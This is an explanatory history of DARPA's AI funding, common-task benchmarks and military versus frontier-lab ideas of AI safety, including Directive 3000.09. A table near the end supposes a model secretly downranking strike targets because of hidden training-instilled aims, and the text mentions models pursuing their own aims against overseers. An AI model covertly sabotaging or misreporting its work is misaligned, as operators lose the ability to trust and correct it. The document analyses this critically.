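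DARPA's Autonomous Land Vehicle gave its best performance in the summer of 1987, when it crossed open country on a route it had chosen itself, driving around gullies, bushes and rocks. One Army officer, who had misunderstood the purpose of the project, complained that the vehicle was huge, slow and painted white. In November Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon told a review panel that the programme was "too much demo-driven", and that the contractor, Martin Marietta, spent much of its effort looking for existing techniques instead of integrating new ones. DARPA dropped the milestones and kept the vehicle as a test bed for researchers, but few of them wanted to use it. The agency cancelled the programme in April 1988, after spending more than $13 million on its first phase.

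Meanwhile Ohlander had paid Carnegie Mellon to build a smaller test vehicle, NavLab. DARPA set aside $1.2 million for the first two vehicles. The NavLab team had no yearly demonstrations to pass, so it could try methods that were accurate but slow. In 1988 Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon, published a neural network that learned to steer from about 1,200 simulated images of roads. In 1995 a later NavLab, using a successor to that system, steered itself for 98% of the way from Washington to San Diego.

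NavLab's money came from the same agency and the same programme, and its researchers also had a concrete goal in autonomous driving, so the comparison does not show that giving researchers freedom works better than requiring useful results. The main difference was how often, and how fast, DARPA required the teams to perform in public. Pomerleau's idea was also lucky, and no way of managing research could have guaranteed it.

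### The pilot's associate

The pilot's associate was supposed to be a "virtual crew member" that would monitor the aircraft's systems, assess threats, suggest tactics, revise the mission plan and respond to some spoken commands. Early studies divided the work among five expert systems, programs that apply large sets of rules gathered from specialists.

The Air Force wanted this project, and its own laboratory in Ohio did most of the planning. DARPA awarded $13.2 million to Lockheed and $8.8 million to McDonnell Aircraft. Both companies agreed to pay half the development costs because they hoped for an advantage in the coming competition to build a new fighter. The prospect of a much larger purchase meant that fairly small research contracts also influenced how the companies spent their own money.

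In a simulator in March 1988, Lockheed's system handled a stuck fuel valve, replanned a mission and advised the pilot on evasive action. The system took 180 minutes to work through 30 minutes of flight, but this didn't worry the planners, who expected faster computers within a few years and largely got them. Its five expert systems also sometimes gave the pilot conflicting advice, and Lockheed made the advice more coherent by having the software infer what the pilot was trying to do. The project stopped because other vital functions did not work well enough in realistic conditions. For example, the software could not recognise certain manoeuvres or accurately predict the positions that would result from them. By about 1991 it was clear that the system would not reach a cockpit.

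That year Captain Sheila Banks and Major Carl Lizza, the Air Force's chief engineer and programme manager for the project, wrote that it had often needed technology that did not exist. They also warned that the field lacked techniques for verifying and validating expert systems, or showing that they do what their designers intended and what their users need. A program that is never used outside the laboratory can do without such checks, so in this case the demand for usefulness brought a safety problem to light, although the project ended before anyone had solved it.

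### Battle management

The naval system was meant to help commanders judge what enemy forces were doing, track their own forces, generate options for a strike, simulate the results and draft an operations plan. DARPA soon split it into one system for fleet headquarters and another for ships, and added a third for land warfare.

The fleet version succeeded largely because of where DARPA built it. The developers worked in a room near the Pacific Fleet's operational headquarters at Pearl Harbor and used the same data the headquarters received. Safeguards kept their experiments from affecting real operations. Navy officers tried each version and told the developers what was wrong. The first expert system arrived in June 1986. By 1987 the system could cut some tasks from 15 hours to as little as 90 minutes, and by the late 1980s the Navy was using two of its expert systems extensively. The shipboard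 version went to sea in 1986 and impressed the Navy, though it could not yet keep up with events in real time.

This still fell well short of the plan, which called for a system of some 20,000 rules that could reason explicitly about uncertainty and explain its conclusions. The developers had made good planning aids for a particular headquarters. But Kahn's programme failed to produce the general-purpose expert systems it had aimed for, and the expert systems that worked, here and elsewhere, were custom-built.

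Roland and Shiman trace much of this failure to DARPA's management. Kahn and Cooper had never settled whether the technology base or the military systems should lead. Both left in 1985, as did Lynn Conway, the computer scientist who had rewritten the plan and was supposed to run it. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme, none of which lasted long. Budget cuts in 1986 and 1987 disrupted the programme further. Its most successful part was computer hardware, especially machines that divided a problem among thousands of processors. The managers of the hardware work increasingly pursued speed for scientific calculation and gave up on machine intelligence. Strategic Computing ended quietly on 30 June 1993, having spent $1,000,417,775.68.

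### DART and the claim that it repaid everything

DART, the Dynamic Analysis and Reprogramming Tool, was one of a few small, well-defined projects that DARPA chose near the end of the programme. It helped planners work out which ships and aircraft were available to move an army, how to load them, and what route each should take. Staff had done most of this by hand, and planning a large move could take weeks. DART cut that to hours. In 1990 the military used it to plan the move of the Army's VII Corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf before the war with Iraq.

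A 1994 report by the American Association for Artificial Intelligence paraphrased a former director of the agency as saying that DART "justified ARPA's entire investment in artificial-intelligence technology". Many people have repeated this claim, but its source is a paraphrase by the field's own professional society, and the former director had good reason to defend the spending. The National Research Council quotes the claim without estimating how much DART saved. The Council's yearly figures show that DARPA spent a total of about $735 million on AI in 1984–88 alone, so DART would have to have saved at least that much to justify the entire investment, before counting spending in the 1960s and 1970s.

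DART was clearly useful, and it may have been worth a great deal in a hurried deployment. But that doesn't justify requiring funded research to be militarily useful, because DART relied on expert systems, a technique with roots in DENDRAL, the chemistry program that Stanford researchers began in 1965 under much looser grants.

### What the funding figures show

The National Research Council reproduces figures that Goldstein published in 1992 for all federal spending on AI research:

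| | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total ($ million) | 105.6 | 157.1 | 252 | 257 | 274 |
| Basic research ($ million) | 44.1 | 63.1 | 81.5 | 85.5 | 86 |
| Applied share of total | 58% | 60% | 68% | 67% | 69% |
| Applied share without Strategic Computing | 22% | 33% | 40% | 48% | 46% |
| Pentagon share of basic research | 73% | 74% | 71% | 69% | 59% |
| Pentagon share of applied research | 92% | 91% | 94% | 94% | 95% |

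Federal money for AI grew by about 160% in four years, and three-quarters of the increase went to work that budget officials called applied. Spending on basic research nearly doubled, though its share of the total fell. The figures therefore don't show that applied projects took money from basic ones. Strategic Computing was mostly an addition to DARPA's existing spending.

The Pentagon's share of basic AI research funding fell because civilian agencies nearly tripled their spending between 1984 and 1988, from $12 million to $35 million. The Pentagon's spending also rose over that period, from $32.1 million to $51 million, although it dropped by $8 million in the last year while civilian spending kept rising. The Pentagon was almost the only federal funder of applied AI research, so a researcher who wanted to build a working AI system with government money had to find a military use for it,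 or at least describe one.

The labels "basic" and "applied" are a bigger difficulty, because the National Research Council warns that they were somewhat arbitrary and open to political influence. Including Strategic Computing doesn't change the basic research figures, so officials counted all of the programme's funding as applied. That included the land vehicle, but also work on new computer designs and university research on vision. If half of the programme's money really paid for basic research, the applied share would have been about 35% in 1984 and 48% in 1988, instead of 58% and 69%. The size of the applied share therefore depends heavily on the labels, but it rises in both cases. It also more than doubled outside Strategic Computing.

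The move towards applied work was probably real, and researchers at the time noticed a change in how DARPA funded them. The figures can't show what researchers did differently as a result, or what they would have done without the Pentagon, since expert systems were selling well in the early 1980s and many researchers wanted to build products anyway. The series also begins in 1984, when Strategic Computing was already under way, so it doesn't cover the shift of the 1970s.

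The recipients of the money also changed. About 60% of Strategic Computing's funds went to industry, and more than 20 of its 30 prime contractors in software and AI were established defence companies. This was a large change from the 1960s, when a few university laboratories received most of the money. It is easier to verify from the contracts than the change from basic to applied work, which depends on how people described the research.

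### Did military funding cause the AI winters?

An "AI winter" is a period when funding and enthusiasm for AI fall sharply after high hopes. The first is usually dated to the mid-1970s, and a second to a period beginning in the late 1980s. A common explanation is that military funders demanded useful results too early and withdrew when they didn't get them.

The demand for military relevance partly explains the decline in AI funding in the 1970s. Heilmeier did cut basic AI research, and this demand helped determine that robotics and speech research would suffer while networking would not. But the field also had a technical problem. Many of its best-known programs worked only in tiny artificial settings, and their methods failed on larger problems. Theoretical work in the early 1970s suggested that faster computers alone would not fix this. Funders without a military mission could be disappointed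 too, since Lighthill reached his harsh verdict for a civilian research council. The largest American laboratories kept most of their money, so the AI winter of the 1970s was mild for them, though it was severe for SRI's robotics group.

The explanation is weaker for the late 1980s, because federal spending on AI was still rising in 1988. The market failed before that spending fell. Companies had bought expensive LISP machines to run expert systems, but general-purpose workstations from firms such as Sun became able to do the same work for less money, and the LISP machine industry collapsed. Software makers moved their expert systems to the cheaper computers, but many customers were finding the systems brittle, because a small change in knowledge or practice could make one useless.

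Military money had helped to inflate that market. Heilmeier promoted LISP machines in the 1970s, and the National Research Council describes their makers as clearly tied to Strategic Computing, a program that drew a great deal of industry investment and venture capital into AI. Some of those companies might never have existed without the program. The Pentagon's demand for applications probably made both the boom and the collapse larger, although cheaper workstations and brittle software were the immediate causes of the collapse.

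The field was also vulnerable because a few officials controlled so much of its funding. Jack Schwartz, who ran DARPA's computing office from 1987 to 1989, saw little promise in expert systems and cut the AI budget. His successor, Barry Boehm, was also sceptical at first, but he restored the money after leading AI researchers visited him and persuaded him that the field's survival depended on DARPA. In both cases, one official's opinion of the science decided the budget, and the armed forces' needs had little influence.

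## Funding calls and yearly tests

During the 1980s, DARPA moved towards funding speech and language research through public calls and yearly tests, an approach it later used more widely. The agency publishes a problem in a call, researchers fit their proposals to it, and every team takes the same yearly test. The resulting ranking helps decide who gets more money, so one official's opinion matters less. A funder can steer a lot of research this way without telling researchers which methods to use.

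### What the calls ask for

Widder and colleagues began their study with 46,175 funding calls that US agencies had posted online between late 2007 and late 2023, of which 9,292 came from the Pentagon. They kept only the PDF files, which left 7,187 documents.

There were far too many calls to read closely, so the researchers used software to find the interesting ones. They searched for keywords with a search engine. Another program grouped calls whose titles differed by only a few characters, which often meant that an agency had reissued the same call in a new year. A topic model sorted passages into 40 themes based on which words tended to occur together. The researchers then read a selection and followed three basic research programmes over time. They did not count how many calls mention weapons or battlefields, so their examples show what Pentagon offices were willing to write, but not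 how typical such language was.

The Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship pays for professors' basic research. Its 2024 call invites "ambitious 'blue sky' research", but its stated aims include new military capabilities and students trained for the defence workforce. The topics it suggests for neuroscientists include brain-machine interfaces that would connect soldiers with AI agents. The "Internet of Battlefield Things" call offered core funding for basic research, but winners could also get money for applied work.

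A professor can ignore such hints, but this would be expensive at a university like Carnegie Mellon, which gets 42% of its research funding from the Pentagon. Widder and colleagues think writing proposals for these calls teaches researchers to see problems as the Pentagon does, and that the label "basic" lets them avoid thinking about how the military might use their work.

This may well happen, but calls show only what funders hoped for, and Widder and colleagues did not examine the contracts that followed. Military language in the paperwork has sometimes had no effect on the laboratory. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) quotes Edward Feigenbaum's recollection that Stanford's AI researchers once had to explain the military relevance of their projects, although what they knew about the military "could be put in a thimble". DARPA staff found the results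 so silly that they wrote the justifications themselves and attached them to the proposals without the researchers ever seeing them. A modern call probably has more influence, since applicants have to read it before they write a proposal.

### "One small problem"

Many of the calls follow a pattern that Widder and colleagues label "one small problem". The officials praise a method, point out a limitation that matters to the armed forces, and ask for research to overcome it. In 2011, for example, they complained that game theory described "emotionless geniuses" rather than "average people with emotions". In 2021 they praised reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, for its "dramatic success" at games like chess and Go, but doubted whether it would work on "problems of practical interest".

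Most grant applications in any science describe earlier work as promising but incomplete, whether or not the military funds the work. The Pentagon influences research by choosing which limitation researchers should work on next.

Within a few years, the officials became more optimistic about deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data. In 2017 and 2018, some calls referred to its "crippling fragility" and suggested that it needed too much data to control military systems. Several forbade applicants to use it, though one 2017 call mentioned it as a way to analyse networks. By about 2020, officials were writing as if AI's success was inevitable. One call that year cited the "success of autonomous cars on US roads", when such cars were still in limited trials. Another, in 2021, predicted that autonomous systems would carry out many cyber tasks within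 ten years. That forecast has held up well, but the officials gave no evidence for it, and both calls acknowledged serious weaknesses in deep learning.

Deep learning had taken over much of academic AI by the mid-2010s, and officials were still forbidding it in 2018, so they can't be the reason it spread. Other techniques also appeared in the calls shortly after becoming popular among researchers. This supports Widder and colleagues' view that funders and researchers influence each other, though researchers seem to have mostly led the choice of methods.

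The Pentagon then spread this trend to other fields. In 2016 it used the Vannevar Bush fellowship to ask neuroscientists for ways to help soldiers cope with sleep deprivation and too much information, and for brain-machine interfaces that could aid recovery from brain injuries. In later years it still sought to help overloaded soldiers but dropped the work on injuries. It also asked for brain research that might inspire new kinds of AI, and for interfaces that would connect soldiers to AI systems.

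In 2010 DARPA asked for a "smart camera" that could recognise actions, such as a person leaving a building, and report them to soldiers. DARPA began the call by criticising computer vision's reliance on statistics and benchmark datasets, the standard collections of examples researchers use to compare their programs. DARPA had helped to make this the normal way to do AI research.

### Speech Understanding Research and the HARPY quarrel

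DARPA learned to agree on tests in advance after failing to do so for Speech Understanding Research. Lawrence Roberts, IPTO's director, started the programme in 1971 against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee under John Pierce, who had also led the critical review of machine translation. Roberts wanted a computer that could understand continuous speech from anyone, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. His advisers, who included Allen Newell and J.C.R. Licklider, recommended 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people. Researchers therefore had a large say in the difficulty of a problem the funder had chosen.

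Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and planned to follow this with another five-year project. The main contractors were Carnegie Mellon, SRI, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, the System Development Corporation, and Bolt, Beranek and Newman. At the end of the five years, Carnegie Mellon demonstrated two systems, HARPY and HEARSAY-I, and Bolt, Beranek and Newman demonstrated one. SRI and the System Development Corporation had built a system together, but nobody tested it.

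HARPY came closest to the goals and may have exceeded them, according to the National Research Council. But DARPA and the researchers had not worked out the details of the test at the start, and they quarrelled over how the testers had handled it. A target of 1,000 words is much easier to meet if speakers may use only certain sentence patterns, because the program then has far fewer words to choose from at each point. The difficulty also depends on who speaks and on whether an answer counts as correct when the program gets the meaning right but misses a word.

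Some researchers and DARPA managers decided the programme had failed, and DARPA ended it without the planned second phase. Licklider thought it had met its main objectives but lacked a "conspicuously good demonstrable device". Other observers thought DARPA had imposed short-term goals on the field too early. A clearer test would have made it harder for the two sides to disagree about whether HARPY had passed, but it might not have saved the programme, since DARPA was cutting basic AI research anyway.

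The programme also paid for an approach that few people in AI then took seriously. James and Janet Baker, graduate students at Carnegie Mellon, built a speech recogniser called DRAGON using hidden Markov models. These treat speech as the audible result of a chain of hidden states, and calculate which words most likely produced the sounds. Most of the Bakers' colleagues were trying to give computers knowledge of grammar and of what a speaker might want to say. DRAGON, which a later account described as "Nothing but numbers", had no such knowledge.

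### Agreed tests and the word error rate

DARPA resumed large-scale speech funding in 1984 as part of Strategic Computing. This time, managers and researchers agreed on the tests beforehand. Charles Wayne, a DARPA programme manager, made evaluation central to the new work. Church and Hestness (2019) argue in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* that no other approach could have won funding in the United States at the time. They write that evaluation "was not a thing" when Church was a graduate student in the late 1970s.

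Managers previously had little evidence for judging projects. Roland and Shiman describe a "code of silence" among grant holders, who avoided embarrassing one another in front of the programme manager, so the manager watched how nervous the speaker seemed and how the audience reacted. According to an abstract from AAAS (2011), the American science association, the common tests began as "an attempt to ensure against fraud". Some researchers also wanted stricter evaluation, including John McCarthy, who called for it in his 1984 presidential address to the field's professional society.

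The new system became known as the Common Task Framework. Every team received the same training data, such as recordings of speech with correct transcripts. Each team built a program and ran it on new recordings. A neutral referee, the National Bureau of Standards (later the National Institute of Standards and Technology), then scored all the results by the same rule.

For speech, the usual score was the word error rate. The referee lines up the program's transcript with the correct one so that they differ by as few changes as possible, then counts three kinds of error:

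- substitutions (S), where the program wrote a wrong word
- deletions (D), where it missed a word
- insertions (I), where it added a word that nobody said

If the correct transcript has N words, then:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a speaker says these ten words, "The supply ship will reach the northern port on Tuesday", and the program writes, "The supply ship will not reach the southern port Tuesday". The program has inserted "not", substituted "southern" for "northern" and deleted "on". Three errors in ten words is an error rate of 30%. Because insertions count as errors, a very bad program can have an error rate above 100%.

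If another program writes, "A supply ship will reach a northern port Tuesday", it has made two substitutions and one deletion, so it also scores 30%. A naval officer could act on this second transcript, but acting on the first would be dangerous. The word error rate gives every word equal weight, which makes it easy to calculate and hard to dispute, but it doesn't measure how much harm the errors would do.

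In 1991, Wayne wrote in *A Snapshot of Two DARPA Speech and Natural Language Programs* that DARPA was investing in the research to secure technology the Pentagon needed, and that the programmes emphasised "objective performance evaluation".

Some researchers disliked the tests at first and felt that DARPA was treating them like schoolchildren. But with the data and the scoring rule, they could also test themselves, and some went from two official tests a year to checking their programs every hour. *More than Marketing?* (2024) describes the method this allowed as hill climbing, in which researchers make a change, see whether the score improves, and continue in whatever direction helps.

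AT&T, Cambridge University and the French laboratory LIMSI also joined the evaluations, and some groups took part without DARPA funding. So DARPA's choice of problem and scoring method influenced the work of people it did not pay, which funding figures don't show.

The tests also helped the statistical approach to win because they counted only errors, whereas a judge impressed by theory might have preferred a program with some grammar built in. In 1992 a Carnegie Mellon system that used hidden Markov models had the best accuracy in DARPA's evaluation. The tests seem to have widened the range of ideas at first, because they gave researchers a way to show that an unfashionable method worked better than the ones leading AI researchers preferred.

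### Tether's races

Anthony Tether, who became DARPA's director in 2001, took testing further with the Grand Challenges, in which DARPA set a goal and left the method to the teams. In 2004 DARPA offered $1 million to the team whose car could drive itself across 142 miles of the Mojave Desert. DARPA chose 15 finalists from 106 applications, and none drove more than nine miles.

Tether doubled the prize, though an ordinary yearly review might have ended the project at that point. Eighteen months later, 195 teams applied to race over 132 miles of desert in Nevada, and five vehicles finished. Stanford University's car, Stanley, won. Sebastian Thrun, who led the team, credited much of its success to machine learning and extensive testing. In 2007 DARPA held a third contest, in an urban setting with traffic. Six teams completed it, and Carnegie Mellon won the $2 million first prize, ahead of Stanford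 and Virginia Tech.

DARPA's Autonomous Land Vehicle of the 1980s had also performed in public, but its contractor could spend months tuning it to one road. The racing teams had to complete a long course in one attempt, against rivals, so they could not rely on a polished demonstration. The prizes in 2005 and 2007 totaled only $5.5 million, about half the original $10.6 million contract for the earlier vehicle, even before adjusting for inflation.

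That comparison understates the cost of the races, because it leaves out the expense of staging them and whatever the teams and their sponsors spent. The teams also benefited from some 20 years of progress in sensors, computers and driving software, much of which DARPA had funded through ordinary grants and contracts. The contests probably brought people and ideas together faster than another round of proposals would have, but they could hardly have worked in 1985.

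Under Tether, DARPA funded broad research as well as narrow tests. Its Personalized Assistant that Learns program brought together more than 20 research institutions to combine learning, reasoning, perception and dialogue in one system.

### From "patient money" to metrics

*To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers experienced these changes. It draws on interviews with 26 people in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, held between November 2022 and May 2023. About two-thirds worked at universities and the rest in industry. The interviewers chose participants for variety and asked them to suggest others, so the sample isn't representative.

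The senior academics remembered a small field where everyone knew each other. They relied on DARPA funding that one of them called "patient money" because it required no deliverables or statement of work. They demonstrated their programs on toy problems, and the same participant said the measure of success was "Oh my God it does that?"

That participant credited Tether with the change. Earlier DARPA grants had gone to crazy ideas that might lead to a breakthrough, whereas Tether's attitude was "show me the metrics", with the same measurements every year. Other participants said Wayne and another programme manager, J. Allen Sears, were also important.

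These memories don't quite fit the records. George Heilmeier demanded deliverables and milestones in DARPA's contract orders in the 1970s, and the yearly speech tests began well before Tether arrived. "Patient money" probably describes some groups in some years, but not DARPA as a whole before 2001. Tether seems to have tightened and extended an existing practice by making good scores a condition of funding in more of the agency's work.

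DARPA wasn't the only cause of the rise of benchmarks. Many participants dated that rise to the late 1990s and early 2000s, when statistical methods were displacing hand-written rules and the field was growing fast. One participant said "the climb started" with the Penn Treebank, a large collection of sentences with their grammar marked, released in 1993. The number of people publishing in the field's main venues rose from 715 in 1980 to 17,829 in 2022. Researchers in a field that large can't judge work by knowing each other personally, so they would probably have needed a common measure whoever was funding them.

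### Faster progress and fewer ideas

Most observers agree that the tests helped good techniques spread quickly. The National Research Council found that all the participants in the speech evaluations rapidly adopted the most successful methods, which then moved into products. In an article summarised by AAAI, the field's professional society, the linguist Mark Liberman and Wayne himself credit DARPA's success in language technology to ambitious numerical goals, several years of steady funding and the common tests. Wayne is not a neutral judge of his own programme, and the summary also mentions larger collections of data and much faster computers. It is hard to say how much of the progress came from the tests, since all of these improved together.

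The National Research Council also thought that the tests may have narrowed the range of approaches. Koch and Peterson make the same case, using 45 interviews, archives and an analysis of 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018. They argue that AI became a "monoculture" devoted to ever larger deep learning models, at the expense of other approaches. If researchers need a record score to publish well, the safest choice is to improve a proven method a little. A new idea usually scores badly at first, and a method gets no credit for being cheap or easy to explain. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) draws on their work and lists several methods that faded quickly after deep learning's boom around 2014, including Bayesian networks and support vector machines.

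The researchers whom Gururaja and colleagues interviewed disagreed sharply about the tests. Some regretted the loss of risky projects and blamed the tests for the lack of funding for neural networks until about 2011. Others said that comparing results had brought people together and helped the field abandon methods that were elegant but didn't work well.

Critics blame benchmarks both for holding neural networks back and for making them dominant. Both complaints can be true, because a benchmark rewards whatever works best with the data and computers of the day. Neural networks did poorly when data and computing power were scarce, then pulled ahead as both became plentiful. In both periods, the tests gave researchers a reason to concentrate on the leading method. A funder could counter this by reserving some money for ideas that score badly, but a programme manager with a yearly ranking to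 report would find that hard to defend.

Military funding is only partly responsible for the use of benchmarks in AI. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a book by the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, traces them back to the late 1950s, long before Wayne's programme. According to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Frederick Jelinek of IBM did much to develop the Common Task Framework, and DARPA's sponsorship and IBM's data then spread it through speech recognition and machine translation. Koch and Peterson say that after 2012 large technology companies began to replace government as the main outside influence on AI by paying for data and computing power. The later version of their study, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, describes benchmarking and deep learning as reinforcing each other, because the tests favoured deep learning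 and researchers came to depend more on tests as they worked with systems that were hard to understand. The strongest case for DARPA's influence is that it made common testing normal in the late 1980s, when few other funders could have done so.

### What today's labs inherited

Modern benchmarks still have much the same parts as DARPA's speech tests. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists a defined problem, a standard dataset split into training and evaluation portions, a scoring rule and a public leaderboard. Companies that have never taken part in a DARPA evaluation announce their models with scores from such benchmarks.

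But a higher score does not always mean a model has the ability the test is supposed to measure. In *Targeting the Benchmark*, Schlangen (2020) describes a test in which programs answered questions about pictures. Some did well without seeing the pictures, because they had learned from the training data which answers usually went with which questions. Researchers then built a better dataset. Schlangen argues that people rarely explain why success on one language task should carry over to another.

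Benchmarks also become obsolete faster now. One person interviewed by Gururaja and colleagues recalled that researchers spent about 20 years improving their scores at labelling parts of speech, while others described newer tests that lasted a few years or only months. Nearly all interviewees thought benchmarks were increasingly insufficient, though many still considered them necessary.

DARPA's speech teams sent their results to a government institute for scoring. This was a form of outside review, one element of a safety culture, but it has often disappeared since. Machine learning researchers later published many test sets online, so developers could score themselves and adjust their models until the numbers improved. Even the independently scored speech tests measured performance rather than danger, so a developer could follow DARPA's example faithfully and still know very little about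 which of its model's errors might hurt someone.

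## What military funders mean by safe AI

The Pentagon has had written rules since 2012 about the failures it most wants to avoid in autonomous weapons. The main one is the "unintended engagement", when a weapon attacks something its operators did not mean to attack. For a military buyer, a safe system reliably does what its commander orders, even when an enemy interferes.

Frontier labs want their models to be reliable too, but they also expect a safe model to refuse some requests, however clear, such as for help with making a biological weapon, and not to pursue its own aims against the wishes of the people responsible for it. So the labs worry that the user or the model itself may be dangerous, whereas military engineers have mostly worried about malfunctions, operators' mistakes and the enemy.

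A presidential order of 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), defines the four qualities it requires of military and intelligence AI:

- reliability: the system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions
- robustness: it keeps up its performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside its "intended operating conditions"
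- steerability: people can shape its internal behaviour so that it pursues the objectives they give it
- controllability: people can monitor what it does and correct it

A safety researcher at a frontier lab could accept all four. The dispute is over who sets the objectives and who makes the corrections. The same order requires agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. The order thus treats a lab's power to cut off a customer as a hazard, though the lab may regard it as a safeguard.

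### One request under both standards

Suppose an intelligence officer gives a general-purpose model satellite images and intercepted messages and asks it to rank 40 buildings for an air strike that evening. The officer has the authority to ask, and a commander and a lawyer will check the list before anyone fires.

| What the model does | Military buyer's view | Frontier lab's view |
|---|---|---|
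| Ranks a school highly because its records are out of date | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Relies on a fake image that the enemy planted | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Secretly ranks some buildings lower because its training made it avoid helping with strikes | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Openly declines because its developer forbids choosing targets | Unsafe: it stopped working during an operation | Safe: it worked as designed |
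| Obeys a later order to send the list straight to the weapons, with no human check | Safe, if the order is lawful and the weapon has passed its reviews | Possibly unsafe, even if lawful |

The first row is realistic. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school in Iran in 2026, reportedly because outdated data labelled it a military facility. This does not show that an AI model chose the target, but a model using the same data could easily make the same mistake.

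Secret sabotage is unsafe by both standards, so a commander has as much reason as a lab to want research on hidden aims. The standards differ on open refusals. An officer whose AI system openly refuses a task can at least turn to another tool, but if missiles are on their way, the delay could kill people.

A lab might forbid the request because it objects to its model choosing targets at all, or because it thinks the model makes too many errors to do it well. The second reason is about reliability, which the Pentagon also cares about, and testing could show whether the model is accurate enough.

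### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the 2012 version defined an autonomous weapon as one that can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023. Breaking Defense reported that Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for the revision, described the changes as "relatively minor clarifications and refinements" and told reporters that the directive did not prohibit any particular weapon.

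The directive's best-known requirement is that designs let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither version explains what level is appropriate or who decides. One defence of the vague wording is that a gun that shoots down incoming missiles has to react much faster than a drone searching for a parked vehicle, so no single level would suit both. But a contractor can't test a design against the word "appropriate". The main alternative, "meaningful human control", is not much more exact. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, 42 states endorsed it in September 2025.

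The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current public text, also sets requirements that are easier to check. Weapons must work as expected in realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. If a weapon can't finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or request input from an operator. Operators must have clear feedback on what the system is doing and clear procedures for switching off its functions.

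Senior officials must also approve most new autonomous weapons twice. The Pentagon's heads of policy and research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development begins. The heads of policy and acquisition and the vice chairman must approve it again before it goes into service. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets or setting requires new approvals.

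However, the directive exempts from this review semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has chosen, and supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming weapons. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, notes that the military fields some weapons capable of acting autonomously as semi-autonomous ones. Officials can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". After the 2023 revision, the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic wrote that nobody seemed ever to have used the review, though there was little transparency. If so, the review may mainly have encouraged designers to stay within the exemptions. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report any waiver within 30 days and explain it, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws.

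The directive also doesn't cover science and technology work, as Horowitz told reporters, so a university professor can spend a whole career on Pentagon grants without having to follow it.

Officials have sometimes described the directive as stricter than it is. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS before the 2023 revision, pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in Pentagon policy. Yet in June 2026 a Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop".

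### The 2020 principles and general-purpose models

The defense secretary adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, and the directive applies them to weapons. Personnel must use appropriate judgement and remain responsible for AI systems (responsible). The Pentagon will try to minimise unintended bias (equitable). Relevant staff must understand how a system works and be able to audit it (traceable). Each system must have "explicit, well-defined uses" and be tested within those uses (reliable). People must be able to disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways (governable).

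The last principle overlaps with the labs' concern about models with aims of their own. The requirement for well-defined uses is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, which customers buy because it can do many things nobody specified in advance. Testers can measure how well it summarises intelligence reports, but the result is weak evidence of how it will plan a raid.

Directive 3000.09 excludes systems that are not weapons, so a model that only recommends targets may fall outside the review, even though its advice could determine which building a pilot bombs. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that links sensors to strikes as a weapon system. In 2026 a House committee proposed requiring guidelines for AI that supports or recommends the use of force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

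### Cuts to the testing office

Several Pentagon offices share responsibility for testing. The research chief oversees tests during development, and the CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, issues guidance on testing AI. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) approves test plans and checks whether major weapons work in realistic conditions. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, by the government watchdog group POGO, recounts that Congress created the office in 1983 after failures that included deadly malfunctions of the M16 rifle. DOT&E resembles the independent internal unit that the nuclear industry's definition of safety culture calls for.

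In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff by about half, from 94 people to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one leader). He said an internal review had found redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons, and the Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year (Military Times, 2025). Senator Warren's office (2025) put the staff cut at 74%, perhaps because it counted the workforce differently. POGO reports that the Pentagon office also dropped 99 programmes from its oversight list.

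In June 2026, GAO, Congress's auditor, reported in *Weapon Systems Testing* that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, as Hegseth intended. But the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. These findings show that the Pentagon lost some of its ability to catch failures, but not that it has missed a dangerous AI system.

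### The update due in September 2026

The June memorandum also ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The new version was supposed to respect the chain of command and keep up with AI's changing capabilities. A week later, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth that he was worried a rushed update might shorten testing or leave commanders less room for judgement. Horowitz, who had left the Pentagon by then, told NOTUS that he was less worried because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons.

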